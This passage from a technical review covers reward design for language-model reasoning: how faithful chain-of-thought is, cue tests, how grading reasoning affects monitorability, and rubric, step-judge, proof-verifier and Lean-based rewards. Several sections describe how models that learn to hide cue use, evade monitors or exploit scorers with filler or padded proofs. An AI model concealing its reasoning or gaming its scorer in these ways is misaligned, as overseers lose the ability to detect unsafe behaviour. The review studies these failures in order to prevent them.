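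Young repeated the test on 12 newer or updated open models, using 498 questions and six similar hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active for each token explained only 7% of the variation in these rates. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size, but the 12 models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

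Models also acknowledged some types of hint far more often than others. The rate was 79.4% for a hint taken from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for an expert's opinion and 35.5% for a reminder of the model's own supposed earlier answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Within Young's data, the rate also depended on the judging method. When the hint was an expert's opinion, a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from a judge that checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A rate like "39% faithful" therefore applies to a model on a particular test, and changing the test can affect the rate more than changing the model.

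These tests all plant a cue, which ordinary questions don't contain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a different justification each time. In that case, something other than the stated reasons is probably producing the "yes". Models trained to think at length were again more faithful, but not entirely.

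### How the choice of reward bears on this

Chua and Evans suggest that reasoning models mention cues more often because of how developers train them. DeepSeek-R1's training relied mostly on outcome rewards, which don't depend on the wording of the reasoning. Developers of earlier chatbots mostly used reward models that scored the entire response, and such a model may well penalize a response that admits to copying a professor.

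To test this, they took pairs of responses to the same question, one mentioning the cue and one not. Both responses in a pair gave the same answer, so an answer checker would have scored them equally. GPT-4o rated each response separately for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the response that didn't mention the cue higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. That response was also usually shorter, so a length penalty would tend to favor it too.

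GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that companies use, and Chua and Evans didn't train a model on its ratings. Some of the prompts told the model not to let the cue influence it, so it was reasonable to give a response a low rating for admitting that influence. But GPT-4o still preferred responses that didn't admit it for the professor and black square cues, where the prompts contained no such instruction.

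How a model learns to reason may matter more than the reward alone. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model on R1's solutions, without any reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the resulting model mentioned the professor 48% of the time. The original Llama model almost never did. Evidently, a model can learn the habit of weighing things in writing by imitation.

### Whether a reward computed from text can secure faithfulness

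A scorer that reads only text can't observe the computation behind it, so it might seem unable to secure faithfulness. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Faithfulness is a relation between the written reasoning and the computation that produced the answer.
2. Different computations can produce the same text.
3. A reward computed from the question and the text gives that text the same score, whichever computation produced it.
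4. Therefore, no such reward can make a model's reasoning faithful.

The first premise is the usual definition. The second is true of any single solution, since the two lines about the pens could come from calculation or from memory. Calculation and memory are easier to tell apart over many questions, because a remembered answer is wrong once the price changes. The two models would be impossible to distinguish by their text only if they wrote the same things with the same probabilities for every question.

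The third premise is true by construction, but the conclusion is too strong. A reward that gives two kinds of rollout the same score can still change how often each occurs. In the MATH experiment, the answer checker scored only the final answers, yet CIR more than doubled because the model needed its written work to get the answers right. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that a reward computed from text can't guarantee faithfulness. If a model can earn the same reward with or without using its written reasoning, the reward doesn't encourage the model to use that reasoning.

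A better reply is to compute the reward from more than the text, so that the third premise doesn't apply. CIR requires a program to cut the reasoning and measure how the model's answer changes. A model whose answer is already fixed at 8 gets a score near 0, while one that uses the reasoning to work out the price gets a higher score for the same lines.

Interventions also have limits. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not its internal workings. The objection fits CIR, which shows that an answer depends on some text but not that it depends on the text's meaning. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write that the Hohokam built temple mounds, and the model then relies on that sentence to choose its answer. Cutting the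 sentence would change the answer, so CIR would be above 0, even though the reasoning never mentions the professor.

A cue test would catch this case because it changes the question instead of the reasoning. Researchers cut the text to find stated reasons that had no effect on the answer, and they add cues to find causes that the reasoning leaves out. Together, the tests cover only the cuts and cues that researchers think to try.

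### Keeping graders off the reasoning

If developers can't fully verify faithfulness, they might still try to improve reasoning by rewarding text that looks good. The danger is that the model learns to change the text without changing what it does. Suppose an exam question accidentally contains part of the answer key. Using it raises a policy's accuracy from 60% to 80%, and a grader subtracts 0.3 whenever the reasoning mentions it:

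| Behavior | Average outcome reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the key | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Uses the key and mentions it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Uses the key without mentioning it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The grader is meant to discourage cheating, but the policy earns the highest reward by cheating without mentioning it. If nobody grades the reasoning, the last two behaviors tie at 0.8, so the policy still has no incentive to mention the key, but it also has none to hide it. The main argument for leaving reasoning unrewarded is that this preserves whatever useful information the text already contains.

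AI companies care about that information because they use written reasoning to watch for unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because reasoning that omits many influences can still be useful to a monitor if it usually mentions the dangerous ones.

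OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has sometimes done so by accident. These accidents affected several models in its GPT-5 series. In a 2026 post, OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects reasoning to become less informative if training puts enough pressure on it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

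Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A policy of not grading reasoning therefore depends on someone checking what each grader receives. Such a policy fails easily, but OpenAI's findings give no clear evidence that brief or partial grading does much harm.

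In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It would be sensible for such documentation to record which graders could read the reasoning, and for how much of the training.

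Leaving reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. OpenAI doesn't give a cause, so the decline isn't evidence for or against grading reasoning. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal but concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model other than reading its reasoning.

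A model's architecture could also reduce how much it needs to write down. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, more of a model's reasoning could happen where nobody can read it. The puzzle experiments give a small-scale reason to take this concern seriously, since models that could solve a task without written reasoning often stopped writing anything useful.

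Those experiments also show a drawback of training without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself. A developer who wants readable solutions can't always rely on outcome rewards, and one who wants valid solutions may need to penalize flawed positives, which requires a person or model to read the reasoning. Using SR as a reward also requires a verifier to read the text, while CIR avoids this problem but rewards delay.

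Fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning looks like the safest of these options. It improved accuracy and both measures on the eight puzzles without grading the reasoning during reinforcement learning. However, it requires a source of worked examples, and a model that imitates them could also copy their omissions. Yu and colleagues didn't use cue tests, so we don't know whether models trained this way would mention a professor's opinion that had changed their answer.

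## Rewards aimed at the reasoning itself

Pan and colleagues argue that developers can build rewards to target reasoning quality directly. Researchers have tried several designs, and four of them differ enough to compare:

| Design | What it scores | Source of ground truth | Failure it addresses | Weakness it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A whole solution, against criteria written for the question | A strong language model | Reward misalignment | The strong model's mistakes |
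| Step judge with an answer checker | Each step and the final answer | A language model and an answer key | Credit assignment errors, some misalignment | Little credit for sound work that ends in a slip |
| Proof grader | A proof and the policy's own assessment of it | Expert grades, later the grader's own | Misalignment where there is no answer to check | Flaws the grader never notices |
| Proof assistant | Every step of a formal proof | The rules of logic | Scorer error | Mistakes in translating the problem |

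### Scoring a solution against a rubric

Mang and colleagues, who classified miracle steps and other flaws, also trained a scorer to penalize them. Their Rubric Reward Model (RRM) takes a question, a solution and a rubric for that question, writes an analysis, and then gives the solution a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics. An example in its instructions gave 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the facts the strategy needs, and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them. The criteria had to fit any valid method and require the checks that flawed solutions tend to skip. The team dropped the problems that Gemini got wrong, which left about 9,000 of 10,000.

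For the pen question, a rubric might give 4 points for finding the number of packs, 4 for multiplying it by the price of a pack and 2 for the right total. Rollout A would score 10, B 6, C 8 and D 0. Unlike an answer checker, this rubric puts C above B.

Gemini then scored a range of solutions against the rubrics, and the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. Its reward was 1 − |ŝ − s|/10, where ŝ is the model's score and s is Gemini's. The team checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores by hand and judged 12 too high and 7 too low. That check tested whether Gemini applied the rubrics correctly, not whether the rubrics caught every flaw. Of the solutions with right answers and a full 10 points from the RRM, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning.

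Even so, the RRM was the best of three scorers at detecting flawed positives, with an F1 score of 0.693. A 4-billion-parameter model given a list of the flaws scored 0.549, and ReasonFlux-PRM scored 0.381.

### What the rubric reward changed

The team trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO for 200 steps, one on final answers and the other on RRM scores. They compared the copies by verified pass@1024, which requires Gemini to approve the reasoning. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on final answers scored 26.7% (8 of 30 problems) and the copy trained on RRM scores scored 62.6% (about 19).

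Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, so much of the gain came from reaching right answers on more problems. The gap between the two measures shrank by about 10 points.

Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to more detailed solutions. However, the team left out every flawed solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't address those cases. Those solutions earn the highest reward of any flawed ones, so the true fall in miracle steps could be smaller than 71%.

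The human labels show a smaller improvement. Annotators found flaws in 38% of the outcome-trained model's right-answer solutions and about 33% of the rubric-trained model's, a difference that could be due to chance. With four attempts per question, the rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions, up from 251 for the outcome-trained model, but both produced about 150 flawed solutions with right answers.

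### One model in three roles

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the RRM and decided which solutions counted as verified. The policy might therefore have learned to produce solutions that Gemini in particular would approve. The human labels offer some reassurance, because Gemini approved 1 of the roughly 150 solutions from the rubric-trained model that humans had labelled flawed, compared with 8 from the outcome-trained model. The paper doesn't mention whether the annotators knew which model had written each solution.

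A separate problem is that only one of the two policies learned from a much stronger model, Gemini, whose judgement might have helped just as much without rubrics. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the comparison too expensive, because scoring 20 steps in each of 10 solutions would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem. Scoring each solution as a whole would take only 10 calls, and the team already made such calls to build the RRM's training data. A second scorer trained on scores Gemini gave without rubrics would be a practical control.

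The RRM also stayed fixed while the policy changed. The team worries that a fixed scorer may undervalue new but valid reasoning. It may also overrate new kinds of flawed reasoning, and a 200-step run gives the policy little time to find them. As evidence against rewarding mere length, the team reports that longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). But hard problems produce both long solutions and failures, so this correlation is inconclusive.

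### Tying a step judge to the final answer

Another design keeps the answer checker and uses a language model to decide which steps lose credit. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, gave this job to general-purpose models with about 70 billion parameters, without training them for it. The judge reads a numbered solution alongside a reference solution and lists the wrong steps in one pass. In the main experiments it did this four times for each solution, and a vote settled the list. Each token then earns

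Rₜ = 2r − eₜ,

where r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and eₜ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step and 0 otherwise. CAPO standardises these rewards over all the tokens in a group to get the advantages.

If every step in the pen rollouts has the same number of tokens, and the judge makes no mistakes, the results are:

| Step | Token reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps of A | 2 | +1.13 |
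| 12 / 3 = 4 in B | 2 | +1.13 |
| 12 − 4 = 8 in B | 1 | +0.31 |
| 12 / 3 = 4 in C | 0 | −0.51 |
| 4 × 2 = 6 in C | −1 | −1.33 |
| 12 × 3 = 36 in D | −1 | −1.33 |
| 36 × 2 = 72 in D | 0 | −0.51 |

D's closing line counts as valid because the judge is instructed not to blame a step for relying on an earlier error. B's subtraction now gets less credit than A's multiplication, but training still reinforces the subtraction. If the group contained three copies of A and one of B, the subtraction would have a negative advantage. As with FAPO's penalty for flawed positives, whether training reinforces or discourages the step depends on the rest of the group.

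However, the judge may never check B's subtraction. Under the published instructions, it first decides whether the solution is correct, and looks for wrong steps only if it isn't. If it treats any solution with the right final answer as correct, it would pass B and give it the same reward as A.

### Why the answer should dominate

With these weights, every token in a correct solution receives a reward of at least 1, and every token in a wrong solution receives at most 0. A policy therefore can't score higher by stopping after a plan, or by writing just "Thank you", than by reaching the correct answer. Policies trained on step scores alone eventually learned to produce both kinds of response.

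The protection disappears if the penalty for wrong steps is too large. When Xie and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5, solutions grew longer and the average reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. The formula suggests why, since with a penalty of 5, B averages −0.5 per token, while a response containing only true restatements averages 0 despite having no right answer. Valid filler also spreads the penalty for any remaining wrong step over more tokens.

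On Qwen2.5-1.5B, only the largest penalty clearly hurt accuracy. The average over three mathematics benchmarks was 29.3% with a penalty of 0.1, 30.2% with 1, 29.5% with 2 and 26.2% with 5. (These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores and differ from the averages printed beside those scores.)

A stricter design would give process credit only when the answer is right. Suppose the reward is the share of valid steps if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then A gets 1, B gets 1/2, and C and D get 0. After standardising, these rewards give the same advantages that FAPO gives this group. The policy can't raise its reward by adding filler to wrong solutions, but it can still exploit the judge in right ones. In the experiments with minimum-form credit, the final collapse came from repetitive solutions with right answers.

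The drawback of this protection is that C, which chose the right operation and made one slip, earns the same reward as D, whose method was wrong from the start. In a long solution, the first mistake may follow dozens of sound steps, and the strict design discards the judge's findings about them. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. CAPO adds the two rewards instead of multiplying them, so the model can still learn from such groups. In a group with two copies of C and two of D, the opening 12 / 3 = 4 would get an advantage of +1 and 12 × 3 = 36 would get −1. D's pointless closing multiplication would also get +1, because the arithmetic is valid.

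### What CAPO's experiments support

CAPO beat GRPO on mathematics by 1.7 to 3.6 points across four models, with the best voting rule chosen for each model. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-7B, from 31.2% to 34.8%. A version of GRPO in which a language model gave one verdict on the whole solution reached 31.1%, which suggests that locating the errors helped.

GRPO was a weak baseline here. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.3% before any reinforcement learning, so GRPO produced no measurable improvement. This may be because Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for this model, 1/25 of the rate in the rubric experiments.

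The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generally improved with more critiques per solution. Its average on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 33.2% with two critiques to 35.0% with eight. Requiring all the critiques to agree worked best for the two smallest models, while looser rules worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. Xie and colleagues suggest that a stronger policy writes more unusual but valid steps, which a strict judge may wrongly reject.

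The reference solution mattered less than the paper's discussion implies. Xie and colleagues argue that having it makes the judge's task much simpler, but removing it lowered the mathematics average only from 33.1% to 32.4%. The benchmarks measure only final answers, so we can't tell from them whether solutions like B became rarer.

### Training a model to grade proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) included proofs in training and used a language model to grade them.

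They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, generated proofs and had experts score a sample of them. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The team then trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, describe any faults and give a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier earned

1 − |s′ − s|,

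provided that it followed the required format.

This reward had the same weakness as an answer checker. A verifier could correctly score a bad proof 0, justify the score with an invented fault, and still earn full reward.

To prevent this, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. Experts rated some of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults it named were real and justified the score it gave the proof, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. An independent check would have been better evidence of improvement, because the verifier was rewarded for high ratings from the same meta-verifier.

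### Paying the policy to admit its mistakes

The verifier then served as the reward for a policy that writes proofs, which the paper calls the generator. At first, when asked to assess its own work, the generator tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well:

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The generator earns nothing if it ignores the required format. With m = 1, the possible rewards include:

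| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets some reward for admitting a fatal flaw but much more for repairing it. This encourages it to look for faults before it finishes.

Suppose the generator outputs B as a proof that 12 pens cost 8 dollars. If the verifier detects that the subtraction is unjustified, the generator receives 0.24 for reporting the problem and 0 for calling the proof sound. If the verifier misses the problem, the generator receives 1 for calling the proof sound. The self-assessment reward therefore favors agreement with the verifier, so it can't correct the verifier's mistakes.

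This design suits developers who don't want to grade a model's thinking, because the verifier grades the finished proof instead. The proof may still differ from how the model found the result.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so the team automated the labelling. They ran many verifier analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones.

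Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier detects only some of the time. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of fault that the verifier never detects. A proof with such a fault receives a 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

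### The results in competitions

Experts graded the final proofs for three competitions. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

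These scores required an extensive search. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks, and every problem it fully solved had such a proof. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

Because experts assigned the scores, this is better evidence than the rubric or CAPO results that a learned judge of reasoning can guide a capable system. It doesn't show how much each part of the reward contributed, since the team reports no generator trained without the meta-verifier or the reward for self-assessment. Other results in the paper are weaker evidence, such as the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on 91 high-school problems, which the team graded with its own verifier. That verifier resembles the one used to train the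 generator.

Later work has extended this approach. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) groups DeepSeekMath-V2 with two newer systems. Aletheia uses Google's Gemini Deep Think to generate, verify and revise proofs for research-level problems. With Nemotron-Cascade 2, compact models write proofs nearly as well as the best open models.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier whose training reward also comes from a meta-verifier, which here compares each analysis with an expert's. The system accepts a proof only if all eight passes accept it, and its F1 score on a held-out test was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 in its "xhigh" setting. But if each pass accepts a sound proof 95% of the time and the passes are independent, all eight accept it only 66% of the time. Requiring unanimity may suit someone deciding which proofs to trust, but using it as the reward in training would leave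 about a third of sound proofs uncredited.

### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant avoids the need for a learned judge. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic. Confident phrasing and unfamiliar style don't affect the check, because the program applies the same rules to every proof and doesn't rely on training data.

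Checking proofs with Lean removes most of the scorer error that affects PRMs and language-model judges. The developer still has to trust Lean's checking program and reject proofs that use Lean's placeholder for unfinished work, because a file containing it can compile even though the proof has a gap.

The formal approach can also compete on hard problems. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, as many as their own system. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several models that learn from Lean's feedback. Kimina Prover, for example, gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise.

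Lean can also supply process rewards. A formal proof is often a series of commands called tactics, each of which transforms what remains to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with feedback on each tactic. If a tactic fails, the method treats the later ones as invalid too. The reward for the whole proof still matters because a policy rewarded only for valid tactics could pad its proofs with trivial facts.

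### The problem of translation

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal theorem, but it can't check whether that theorem means the same as the original question. Rollout B's line 12 − 4 = 8 is true, and Lean would accept it as arithmetic. But B would fail if the theorem were that 12 pens cost 8 dollars, assuming that 3 pens cost 2 dollars and that cost is proportional to the number of pens, because nothing in B connects the cost of 12 pens to 12 − 4. Rollout A connects its arithmetic to the cost through the price of a pack. If the translator had instead written the theorem as "12 − 4 = 8", Lean would accept B.

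A translator could make the subtler mistake of using natural numbers for the price of one pen. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 2/3 of a dollar would become 0. Contradictory assumptions are worse because any conclusion follows from them, so a policy could earn full reward on an impossible problem with a proof that Lean correctly accepts.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning* treats this translation, called autoformalization, as a separate stage before proof generation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* argues that rewards from an environment such as Lean most clearly separate the policy from the evidence used to score it. It also warns that the reward can stay high when the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. If the policy translates its own problems, training may favor translations that are easy to prove. A developer can avoid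 that incentive by finalizing the formal statements before training.

Most reasoning is in ordinary language, so researchers have also used Lean to label proofs written that way. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels a proof correct only if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. It then trains a 4-billion-parameter verifier to label each step. The verifier's reward depends on both the share of correct steps it approves and the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so it can't score well by approving nearly everything.

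LeanPRM's labels are less certain than Lean's verdicts because they also depend on the reviewing model. If that model overlooks a gap in the written proof that the formal version fills, the verifier learns to accept the gap. The trained verifier can also make mistakes on new proofs, since Lean supplies its training labels but doesn't check its later verdicts.

### Testing a reasoning reward

The most direct test is to have experts grade solutions from two policies, one trained with the reward and one without it, while hiding which policy wrote each solution. Both policies should attempt the same questions the same number of times. The experts should count both sound solutions per attempt and flawed solutions per right answer, because a reward can affect the two differently, as the rubric reward did.

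Such tests need more solutions when the expected change is smaller. A team would need about 1,400 right-answer solutions from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flawed share from 38% to 33%, but only about 100 to detect a fall to 20%. The real numbers would be higher because solutions to the same question tend to share flaws.

Experts can't grade every checkpoint, so developers also need automatic judges. These should come from a different model family than the training scorer and be trained on different labels. Using Gemini to judge a policy trained with Gemini's rubrics doesn't meet this standard, and neither do DeepSeek's tests with its own verifier. If the training scorer's ratings keep rising while an independent judge's ratings stay flat, the policy is probably exploiting the scorer.

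The team should also measure the scorer's accuracy on solutions from later in training. Suppose that throughout training, half of the policy's solutions that reach the right answer have flawed reasoning, and the scorer approves 90% of the sound ones. If it approves 10% of the flawed ones at the start and 40% at the end, its overall approval rate rises from 50% to 65% although the reasoning hasn't improved. Experts could label new solutions at several checkpoints to detect the change, and the team could use those labels to retrain the scorer.

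In Lean, the theorem statements need more testing than the proofs. Experts can compare a sample of the formal theorems with the original problems, focusing on hard problems that the policy solved in a few lines. A program can also try to derive a contradiction from each theorem's assumptions and remove the theorem from training if it succeeds.
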